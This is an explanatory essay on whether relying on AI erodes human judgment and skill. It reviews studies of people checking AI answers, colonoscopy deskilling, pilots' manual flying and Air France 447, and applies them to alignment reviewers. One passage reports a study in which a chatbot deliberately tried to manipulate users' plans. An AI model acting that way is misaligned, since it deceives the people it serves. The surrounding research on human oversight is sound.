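On seven of the eight datasets, people without help corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was more accurate overall. This is the best argument for keeping people involved even when an AI scores higher than they do. A second AI could still do part of the checking. On the questions that the researchers set aside for testing, Sonnet scored 67.0%. Choosing perfectly between Sonnet's answers and Gemini's would have raised the score to 74.9%, while choosing perfectly between Sonnet's answers and people's would have raised it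 to 79.1%.

When a person and an AI give different answers, it is hard to know which to believe. Shi and colleagues tried rules for choosing between the two answers, such as taking the person's whenever the AI's confidence was low. They compared 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even the best rule for each combination did on average 0.3 points worse than always relying on either the people or the AI, whichever was more accurate overall. Xu and colleagues had gained only 0.4 points over AI alone with a similar approach. Teams of people and AI fail to beat their best member in 70% of studies, according to *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026).

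The rules failed mainly because confidence is a poor guide to error. If we compared one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right one would have the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer five times out of five, so a rule based on its consistency overrode 39 correct human judgments. Another rule, fitted to past results, always chose Gemini's answer, so it was wrong on all 418 questions that only the people answered correctly.

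An AI assistant's help can also remove the differences between human and AI judgments that make combining them worthwhile. Sonnet's confidence on the insider-trading question was low enough that a rule could have passed the question to a person. A person working alone would have corrected the mistake, but one who had just read Sonnet's argument would not have.

### Help that shows evidence and leaves out the verdict

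*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports more success in a study at Google DeepMind. People checked whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate, and the researchers varied what a fact-checking AI showed them. The researchers focused on the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, where the AI's confidence was lowest.

When people saw only the AI's search results and quotations from sources, they were right on 79.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. On sentences the AI had misjudged, they did no worse than people without help (64.0% compared with 61.5%). When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they did even better where the AI was right, but significantly worse than people without help where it was wrong. Another study, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), also found that people missed more AI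 errors when the supporting material recommended an answer.

Jain and colleagues then accepted the AI's verdict where it was confident and otherwise used the majority view of people who were given evidence. This gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone, which supports the reply that well-designed help can make up for some missing skill. But reviewers can't look up whether an honesty test measures honesty the way they can check a sentence against a quotation. An assistant could show an alignment reviewer the raw transcripts or the code behind a result, but the reviewer would have to know what to look for.

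The benefit also disappeared once the workers were more accurate on their own. In a later round with the same pool, average accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped them, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. Many had used some form of the assistant between the rounds, so it did not obviously stop them from learning, though the average could also have risen because weaker workers left. Help that suits beginners can make more skilled people less accurate, and a team that tests an assistant only on beginners might not notice.

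### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another way to protect people's judgment is to have them decide before they see the AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this as one of several "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people stop and think. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion.

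When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the forcing designs and 49% for people with no AI. Forcing therefore made up less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the AI's advice. Overall accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%), because people did better when the AI was wrong but slightly worse when it was right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the benefit was not specific to deciding first. People also tended to like the more effective designs less, which could make them hard to keep in use.

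Newer results are mixed. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known brain-teasers. Those who could answer first and then consult ChatGPT scored 66.7% and asked it about twice as many questions as those who had it from the start, who scored 48.8%. ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so the experiment shows that the first group made better use of good advice, but it did not test whether they would catch bad advice.

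*From Tool to Teammate* was a randomised trial of clinicians working with an AI on diagnostic cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who formed their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone scored 87%, so following it was usually a good idea. Asking people to decide first may reduce accuracy when the AI is better than they are, and an alignment team would have to weigh that loss against the errors it hopes to catch this way.

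Making people think more doesn't always help. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. A simple warning at the right moment reduced how often people followed the chatbot's recommendations from 72% to 54%. When they also had to write a response to the warning, the rate was 63%, not clearly different from the rate with no warning. Each group had only 30 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

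The most promising approach is the "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared this with the usual approach of showing a person the AI's advice to accept or reject. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets tested, which included medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation. The paper attributes this to people's difficulty in telling good advice from bad. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports that, on six datasets, the method also needed 28–44% fewer human decisions than a majority vote among people and was up to 10 points more accurate.

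An alignment team could do something similar by having a reviewer write down whether an experiment supports its conclusion before reading an AI's review of it. The team would then look more closely wherever the two disagree. But if the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake, they will agree, and comparing their answers won't catch it. In Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet and people working without help were both wrong on the same 22% of questions, though they didn't always give the same wrong answer.

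The method also relies on the skill that delegation might erode. A reviewer who can no longer judge an experiment alone adds little by going first, and will mostly produce disagreements for someone else to settle. Going first would at least give reviewers regular practice at judging without AI, and they would get feedback whenever a colleague settled a disagreement. None of these experiments tested whether that practice keeps people's judgment from declining.

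## Endoscopists tested without the AI they had become used to

To find out whether AI help makes experienced people worse at their work, researchers have to watch them work without it after they have got used to it. The best-known such study looked at endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, reported that 19 endoscopists in Poland, working without AI, found growths in fewer patients after their clinics had started using it than before. Critics have proposed other explanations for the fall, and studies in Norway and Japan found no decline.

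### What endoscopists look for and what the AI does

In a colonoscopy, the endoscopist passes a flexible tube about as thick as a finger into the patient's large intestine. Channels in the tube carry light, air to smooth out the lining, water to rinse it and instruments, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Clinical Gaze*, a study based on watching such procedures. A monitor shows the inside of the bowel. The endoscopist inspects the lining mainly while drawing the tube back out, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Removing them prevents some cancers. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, endoscopists in routine practice miss 20–26% of adenomas, and a higher share of tiny or flat ones.

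The AI analyses the video as it comes in and marks anything on the screen that looks like a growth. The endoscopist still steers the tube and decides which marks to look at more closely. The AI can't mark a growth behind a fold that the endoscopist has not opened up.

Clinics judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of their colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer later. The rate doesn't measure what share of the patients with adenomas an endoscopist identifies, because nobody knows how many patients have them. An endoscopist who finds adenomas in 28 of 100 patients has a rate of 28%, whether 35 or 40 of those patients had them. The rate can fall because endoscopists miss more or because fewer of their patients have adenomas.

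### The fall in detection at four Polish clinics

The four clinics began using an AI detection system in November and December 2021. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before that with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each clinic after the AI arrived, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 procedures, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

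| Colonoscopies done without AI | Before the AI arrived | After |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 795 | 648 |
| Procedures that found an adenoma or cancer | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| Adenomas per procedure | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Adenomas per patient with any | 1.91 | 1.92 |
| Advanced adenomas per procedure | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Procedures that found cancer | 6 (0.8%) | 8 (1.2%) |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The researchers then adjusted for patients' age, sex and reason for referral, and for differences between endoscopists. The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.89).

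The rate fell at all four clinics, and only four endoscopists improved. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect and were surprised by how large and consistent it was. But the effect was uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, and the men's drop could be chance. With so few people, the difference may have nothing to do with sex, but the five women account for about two-thirds of the overall drop.

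Endoscopists found cancers and advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before. Siddique, a gastroenterologist interviewed for UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, explains that large growths are easier to see. So patients may have come to little harm, although cancers and advanced adenomas were rare enough that the study could have missed a modest change.

With the AI running, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 25.3% of procedures (186 of 734). Without it, they found one in 22.4% during the same months, though the difference could be due to chance. The rate with AI was still lower than the rate before the AI was introduced.

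### How the AI came to be on or off

Accounts of the study differ on when the endoscopists had the AI. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a news report for *Nature*, writes that they had the tool on some days and not on others. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, refers to a fall after the AI's "withdrawal", which sounds as if the clinics had taken it away. (The editorial also places the fall mainly among less experienced endoscopists, but the study had none.) Even the researchers who ran the study, replying to letters about it, wrote that AI had been "withdrawn".

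Lenharo's account is correct. The clinics were taking part in a trial of AI for cancer screening, which assigned people to a colonoscopy with or without AI according to the date, and the equipment switched the AI on or off automatically. Patients who came for other reasons, such as symptoms or a follow-up check, were also examined with or without AI depending on the day, and Budzyń and colleagues studied those patients.

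The endoscopists did not choose which patients to examine without AI. If they had, the results would have been very hard to interpret. But this safeguard helps only in comparing days with and without AI after the system arrived. The main result compares one season with the next, and anything else that changed between them could have caused the drop in detection. The study had no clinics that went without AI throughout, so the researchers could not check whether detection would have fallen anyway. Gastroenterologist Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper does not make clear whether the trial had randomly assigned every patient in the later group.

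### Other things that changed that winter

The later patients were slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62), which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for both hardly changed the result. However, the researchers adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from those 60 or over, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred. Zhou thinks some differences between the groups probably remain.

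The clinics' work also changed after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, because they used the free slots for patients on their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that endoscopists with a fuller schedule may have been rushed or tired. The figures don't establish that the endoscopists were busier, because the counts leave out the screening work that had stopped. But patients from the waiting list may have differed from earlier ones in ways the records don't show. The study also has no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether they were hurrying.

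The results with the AI running give some support to these explanations. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. The same increase from 28.4% would have brought the Polish clinics to about 34%, but they reached only 25.3%. Detection was therefore lower than expected both with and without the AI. A change in patients or workload would explain this, and so would a general decline in how carefully the endoscopists looked, since the AI can only analyse the parts of the lining they bring into view.

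The number of adenomas found per patient with at least one did not fall, which is another small hint that the patients had changed. Endoscopists who look less carefully should miss some second and third adenomas too. But the expected drop would be small, and the estimate is uncertain by about 0.36 in either direction.

Chance may also explain why rates fell more at some clinics than at others. The highest starting rate, 39.7%, fell by 12.1 percentage points. Siddique takes this kind of pattern as a sign that the best performers are most at risk. Budzyń and colleagues point out that a clinic with an unusually high rate in one period will often have a more ordinary one in the next, whatever happens in between.

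### Lost skill or less attention

Even if the AI did cause the fall, it is doubtful that the endoscopists had lost a skill through lack of practice, because they had not stopped practising. On average, each did about 42 of the study's unaided procedures before the AI arrived and 34 afterwards, along with about 39 using AI. That is a small change for someone who has done more than 2,000. Osmani questions whether a doctor with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the endoscopists may have changed their habits instead.

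Budzyń and colleagues lean towards a change in behaviour as the explanation. They suppose that people who often have AI support become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen while AI was running, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov say the likely habit is waiting for the AI's marks instead of searching the lining systematically. Neither experiment tested whether the habit persists when the AI is off, as it must have done in Poland if this explanation is right. The endoscopists there could see whether the AI was on.

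Automation bias, as some commentators called the result, is a poor fit because with the AI off there was no wrong answer to accept. In another letter, published under the study's own title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish the result from automation bias and propose "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and put their attention elsewhere, for example into exposing more of the bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the ability to work without the tool. This is a reasonable account of what could happen, but they also say the study shows it already happening. Budzyń and colleagues measured what the endoscopists found, and none of their measures clearly improved, so there is no evidence of where the attention went.

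The explanations call for different remedies. An endoscopist who has stopped searching carefully could start again the same day after a reminder, while one who no longer recognises a flat adenoma would need retraining. A researcher could find out which explanation is right by showing endoscopists recorded videos, telling them it is a test, and comparing their scores with earlier ones. Budzyń and colleagues had only routine records. In their reply to the letters, they describe the study as meant to generate hypotheses and call for carefully designed trials to find out whether the effect is real.

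### Studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian endoscopists, who each worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) The researchers measured the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the growth is an adenoma.

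| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced endoscopists found more with AI. Their later rate without AI looks higher than their first, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which endoscopists had done the procedures. Some had done very few in the last phase. Among the experienced endoscopists, three had lower rates at the end than at the start and three had higher rates.

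The Norwegian study is weaker evidence against the Polish result than it first appears. For the experienced group, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The study also ignored polyps under 5 mm, which include many of the growths that AI mostly helps people find.

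Pedersen and colleagues stress the difference in timing. They tested the Norwegian endoscopists after the AI had gone for good, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. They suggest that the effect may be temporary and fade once people stop using AI. This fits a lapse of attention well, but it would also fit a skill that people lose and quickly regain, because the Norwegians had some time to practise without AI during the last phase.

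The Japanese study resembles the Polish one more closely, since endoscopists went back and forth between working with and without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed one hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. It compared 2,356 procedures with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53. Detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving even in the rooms without AI, and the others stayed about the same.

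Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for endoscopists to improve for reasons unrelated to AI. Such improvement could hide some loss of skill. The *Endoscopy* editorial finds the study reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. Still, if alternating between work with and without AI always reduced detection by a fifth, three years of data from one hospital would probably have shown some sign of it.

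Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that endoscopists in the Japanese data found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it. They suggest that AI may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team answers that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so endoscopists would be unlikely to need AI to see them. The team thinks the patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. If Henry and East are right, AI does this harm while it is running, and a good detection rate could conceal it.

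#### Whether deskilling exaggerated the benefits of AI

Budzyń and colleagues also point out that many earlier trials compared procedures with and without AI. If using AI makes endoscopists worse without it, these comparisons exaggerate how much the AI helps. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, avoid this problem by comparing US veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 hospitals that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not. Since the study had not given the second group any AI, deskilling is unlikely to explain the gap, so at least some of the benefit seems real. Dominitz and colleagues did not measure how endoscopists with AI performed when it was off, and they describe the risk of deskilling as undetermined.

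There is even less evidence on beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later did better on quality measures, but it studied only six endoscopists. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that an editorial on the veterans' study warns of never-skilling and suggests that AI could be a crutch that hides what trainees can't do until they have to work without it.

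### How strong the evidence is

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for studies of doctors who performed worse without AI after using it, and found direct evidence only in the Polish study. Another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. Still, 77% of physicians in a US survey that Lenharo cites feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

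The endoscopy studies give little support to the idea that a few months of AI use makes experienced doctors permanently lose a skill. Doctors who are used to AI may still search less carefully when they don't have it. The Polish study is some evidence for this, but changes in patients and clinics could explain some or all of the fall in detection. The Japanese results suggest that the effect, if it exists, doesn't occur everywhere.

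One reason may be that endoscopists differ in how much they rely on AI. In *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used AI. Early-career endoscopists tended to respond to every alert, mid-career endoscopists treated the AI as a backup, and most late-career endoscopists found the false alarms distracting and stopped using it. Endoscopists who ignore the AI have no reason to become dependent on it. By that logic, the very experienced Polish endoscopists should have been among the least affected, although they could not choose to leave the AI off on days when the equipment switched it on.

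### Why the clinics could see a decline at all

Bainbridge's plant operators got out of practice over years of monitoring, but the Polish endoscopists had decades of experience and had used AI for only three months. If the AI caused even half of the fall, experience protects skill less than one might hope, and an alignment team could not assume that past experience will keep its senior researchers reliable as reviewers for years.

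The fall was discovered only because the screening trial kept switching the AI off. If the AI had run every day and raised detection as much as in earlier trials, the clinics' detection rate would have risen, and nobody would have had a reason to ask how the endoscopists would do alone. An alignment team that uses AI in every review is in the same position. Its results may be better than ever, but they would not show what the reviewers could still find without AI.

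Lost skill is also easier to measure in endoscopists than in alignment researchers. A laboratory can check the result of every colonoscopy, and clinics had recorded detection rates for years before they introduced AI, so they had a baseline. A team that reviews alignment experiments usually has no record of how many flaws its members used to catch. The endoscopists' task is also narrower. Searching a video for growths is something like searching code for bugs, where lapses in attention cause many of the mistakes. Deciding whether ten studies share a false assumption is less like that, and the colonoscopy studies provide little evidence about how well people keep that ability.

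## Airline pilots and hand flying

Flying an airliner is a broader task than searching a video for growths, because pilots have to control the aircraft, keep track of the flight and work out what has gone wrong when instruments disagree. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested these skills separately in airline pilots who were used to automation. Most could still control the aircraft well by hand, but many lost track of where they were or mishandled faulty instruments.

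These pilots had never stopped flying, but for years they had supervised machines that did much of the work, as alignment researchers may come to supervise AI agents. The study therefore offers some evidence on whether supervising is enough to keep a skill.

### What the automation took over

On a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the flight controls and the autothrottle sets the engine power. A flight director calculates and displays the control movements needed, so even a pilot flying by hand can follow its commands. Before departure, pilots enter the route into a flight management computer, which then tracks the aircraft's position and steers it from one point to the next. Another system detects faults, alerts the pilots and often recommends what to do.

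When these systems fail, pilots have to read their speed, height and heading from basic instruments and decide how to move the controls. They may also have to navigate with charts and radio beacons and find a fault that no warning has identified. They rarely do all this in normal service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that pilots use automation 90% of the time in flight, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016).

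Pilots still have two ways to practise. Many airlines let them switch the automation off now and then, and all pilots are supposed to check its work. When the computer calculates where to begin the descent, for example, they should make a rough calculation of their own.

### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

Casner and colleagues recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying. Each had a session of about five hours in a full 747-400 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. They flew into Memphis, an airport new to most of them. A copilot working with the researchers carried out tasks on request but gave no advice.

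To test hand flying, the researchers had 16 pilots follow a programmed route with full automation, then by hand with the flight director, and then by hand without it. All of the pilots had trained thoroughly in flying without the autopilot or flight director, but only two still practised it even sometimes. On the way to the airport, the pilots were more than 10 knots off the assigned speed 15% of the time without these aids, compared with 8% under full automation, though that difference could be due to chance.

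The pilots had more trouble in the "missed approach", a busy phase in which the pilot gives up on landing and climbs away. Speed errors rose to 38% in one of the hand-flown conditions, compared with 6% in the other (the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which was which). Casner and colleagues conclude that the pilots were somewhat rusty but had largely kept their ability to control the aircraft.

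The pilots did worse when they had to navigate by radio beacon instead of by computer, a skill none of them still practised. Fifteen of the 16 could tune the equipment, and 15 could fly to a beacon, so they had not forgotten how to use it. But four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum permitted height, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error.

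The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally announce them.

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Consequence | Diagnosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 12 left their assigned altitude | 13 |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 6 left their assigned heading | 9 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall | 15 |

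Pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong. They were less reliable at the next step, which was to compare the suspect instrument with another one. All five who failed to do this with the altimeter left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, there was no good reading to compare them with, and half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times. (An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.)

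These results suggest that a reviewer might keep the ability to write code or read a plot while getting worse at following an experiment's logic or tracing an odd result to its cause. The pilots had learned the tested skills in training, so they had probably lost some of them. But Casner and colleagues can't show how much, because they had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had kept practising. In a real cockpit, the copilot would also have pointed out some of the mistakes.

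#### Recent practice and precision

Pilots' ability to fly by hand can also deteriorate. *Flying the Needles*, a study of airline pilots, measured how far they strayed from the correct path while landing on instruments. Recent flying practice predicted their precision better than total experience or time since flight school did. Long-haul pilots, who get less practice, did worse.

This fits Casner and colleagues' results, because they counted only fairly large errors, such as being 300 feet off the assigned altitude. A pilot can become less precise without making errors that large. Long-haul and short-haul pilots may also differ in ways other than practice.

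### Whether supervising kept the pilots in practice

A researcher asked the pilots roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something unrelated. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with full automation and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Automation is supposed to free pilots to follow the progress of the flight, but these pilots used some of the freed attention to think about other things.

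Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). Mind-wandering was not clearly related to errors in controlling the aircraft. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they "set it and forget it".

If they are right, a researcher who predicts and checks each step of an agent's work might stay in practice without running the experiments, while one who reads only the final report would not. However, the study recorded what pilots thought about during one day in a simulator, which is weak evidence of how they had supervised the automation over the years. A pilot who was distracted that day could have made more errors without having lost any skill. With only 16 pilots, the correlation with navigation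 errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

Some of the errors look more like lapses of attention than forgotten knowledge. Four pilots read a lower altitude from the chart, said it out loud and then failed to descend to it. Like the Polish endoscopists, they may have lost a habit rather than a skill, in their case the habit of asking what comes next.

### How fast unused skills fade

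Casner and colleagues' results resemble those of a 1971 experiment. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and then retested them. The pilots had kept most of their ability to control the aircraft, but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

Research on other skills also finds that people lose mental skills faster than physical ones when they stop practicing. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, describes a 1998 review in which Arthur and colleagues combined results from 53 articles. After a period without practice, performance fell by 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. A fall of one standard deviation would take an average performer below about 84% of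 the original group. A later review by Wang and colleagues, limited to skills relevant to work, found smaller losses, but people again kept physical skills better.

The mental tasks in these reviews are poor stand-ins for judging research, because they include memorising nonsense syllables. Half of Arthur and colleagues' results also came from gaps of a week or less. Wang and colleagues found that people retained complex skills better than simple ones on two of three measures of complexity, which is mildly encouraging for researchers.

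The best current estimates of how fast unpracticed skills fade come from *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a review of 457 reports that grew out of Tatel's dissertation. Without practice, people lost half of what they had gained in training after about six and a half months when measured by accuracy, and after about 13 months when measured by speed. Someone who returns to a skill after half a year may therefore work nearly as fast as before but make noticeably more mistakes. The two measures are hard to separate, though, because people can often become more accurate by slowing down.

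These estimates apply only to skills that involve movement, such as performing surgery or assembling equipment. They also measure the loss of what people gained in their initial training, and someone with decades of experience may lose less. A researcher who delegates experiments would not stop practising altogether, and Tatel found signs that even occasional practice can slow the decline.

Tatel also describes evidence that people can relearn a lost skill quickly, as one Anthropic engineer expected to do with software skills. The early psychologist Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained in 11 days. But a pilot who needs a skill in an emergency has no time to relearn it.

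### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The official account, in the French accident investigator BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), is more complicated than pilots having forgotten how to fly without automation.

Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain was resting, and the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed steeply, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and didn't recognise the stall either. Less than three minutes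 later, the aircraft hit the sea.

The copilots lacked a skill they needed, but they may never have had it, which is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. They had received no in-flight training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in responding to unreliable airspeed readings there. They had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and expecting the warning.

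The instruments made the problem harder to understand. The crew received no message that the speed readings disagreed, and no display showed the angle at which the wings met the air. The flight director's commands disappeared and reappeared, and may have encouraged the wrong movements. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the system treated its angle readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Sometimes when the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted.

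BEA also stresses that surprise disrupted the copilots' thinking and cooperation. Pilots in earlier incidents had likewise tended to dismiss stall warnings as false, so this crew's first reaction was not unusual. By contrast, in Casner and colleagues' simulator, where the pilots knew they were taking part in an experiment, 14 of the 16 lowered the nose at the first stall warning, although only five added power.

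Some evidence suggests a wider loss of skill. An internal Air France review had found that some long-haul pilots flew poorly, and the BEA thought training practices made it harder for pilots to acquire or maintain basic flying skills. But the crash is much stronger evidence that automation can suddenly leave people in a situation they have never practised than that these two pilots had once been able to handle it.

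### Rules for keeping pilots in practice

At the time of Casner and colleagues' study, general US rules let a pilot go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers. Pilots lost permission to fly on instruments, which demands more mental work, after only six months. These limits do little to make airline pilots practise without automation. The pilots in the study had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year, but most hardly ever flew without the flight director.

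The FAA has tried other ways to deal with this. In January 2013 it issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand, and it updated the alert in 2017, according to Informa Markets' *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation…*. Later in 2013 it adopted a training rule that gave airlines until 2019 to add simulator exercises. These include flying departures and arrivals by hand, recovering from stalls, and handling the loss of reliable airspeed readings, which began the Air France accident.

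#### What the auditors found

In 2016 the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reported that the FAA could not tell how often airline pilots flew by hand, or whether their training was enough to maintain the skill. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it in "low-threat" environments, but its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how long pilots should train to fly by hand.

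Formal checks did not necessarily show how well pilots could fly without automation. A pilot who carried out evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most candidates switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of a mistake while being graded. A test of unassisted skill has to prevent candidates from doing this.

Pilots' own accounts of their hand flying were not a reliable measure of their skill. The auditors cite a Flight Safety Foundation study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When they had to fly on basic instruments alone, their average scores were below the FAA's standard on every manoeuvre, from take-offs to holding patterns. The study shows that people can overestimate a skill they believe they are practising, though it doesn't show that these pilots had once been better.

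The FAA knew even less about how well pilots supervised the automation. Its inspectors said the only way they knew to assess this was to listen for the calls pilots make when they notice or change something. Industry experts suggested testing whether pilots detect changes to the autopilot's settings or departures from the planned path, which would work much like planted errors. The FAA agreed to define pilots' monitoring duties but rejected the auditors' proposal to base training on measures of how well pilots carried them out.

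The FAA answered that its 2013 training rule already added requirements for hand flying. The auditors were not satisfied, because the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra training would be enough.

#### The guidance in force in 2026

The FAA's main guidance on the subject is now *Flightpath Management* (2022). It says each pilot should be "fully capable" of flying the aircraft by hand, and airlines should identify suitable opportunities for pilots to practise on ordinary flights. It also recommends that airlines train pilots to monitor the flight under every combination of manual and automatic control. The guidance is not binding, and airlines can meet the underlying training rules in other ways. The FAA still listed it as active in January 2026, and in May the pilots' association AOPA urged operators of turbine aircraft to follow it.

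### Whether the rules work

There is little direct evidence that these measures preserve skill. By 2016, the FAA had not determined whether its 2013 alert had led pilots to fly by hand more often or more skillfully. Neither Casner and colleagues nor *Flying the Needles* tested pilots before and after a change in the rules. Accident figures would be hard to interpret because automation prevents many errors and has helped make flying safer.

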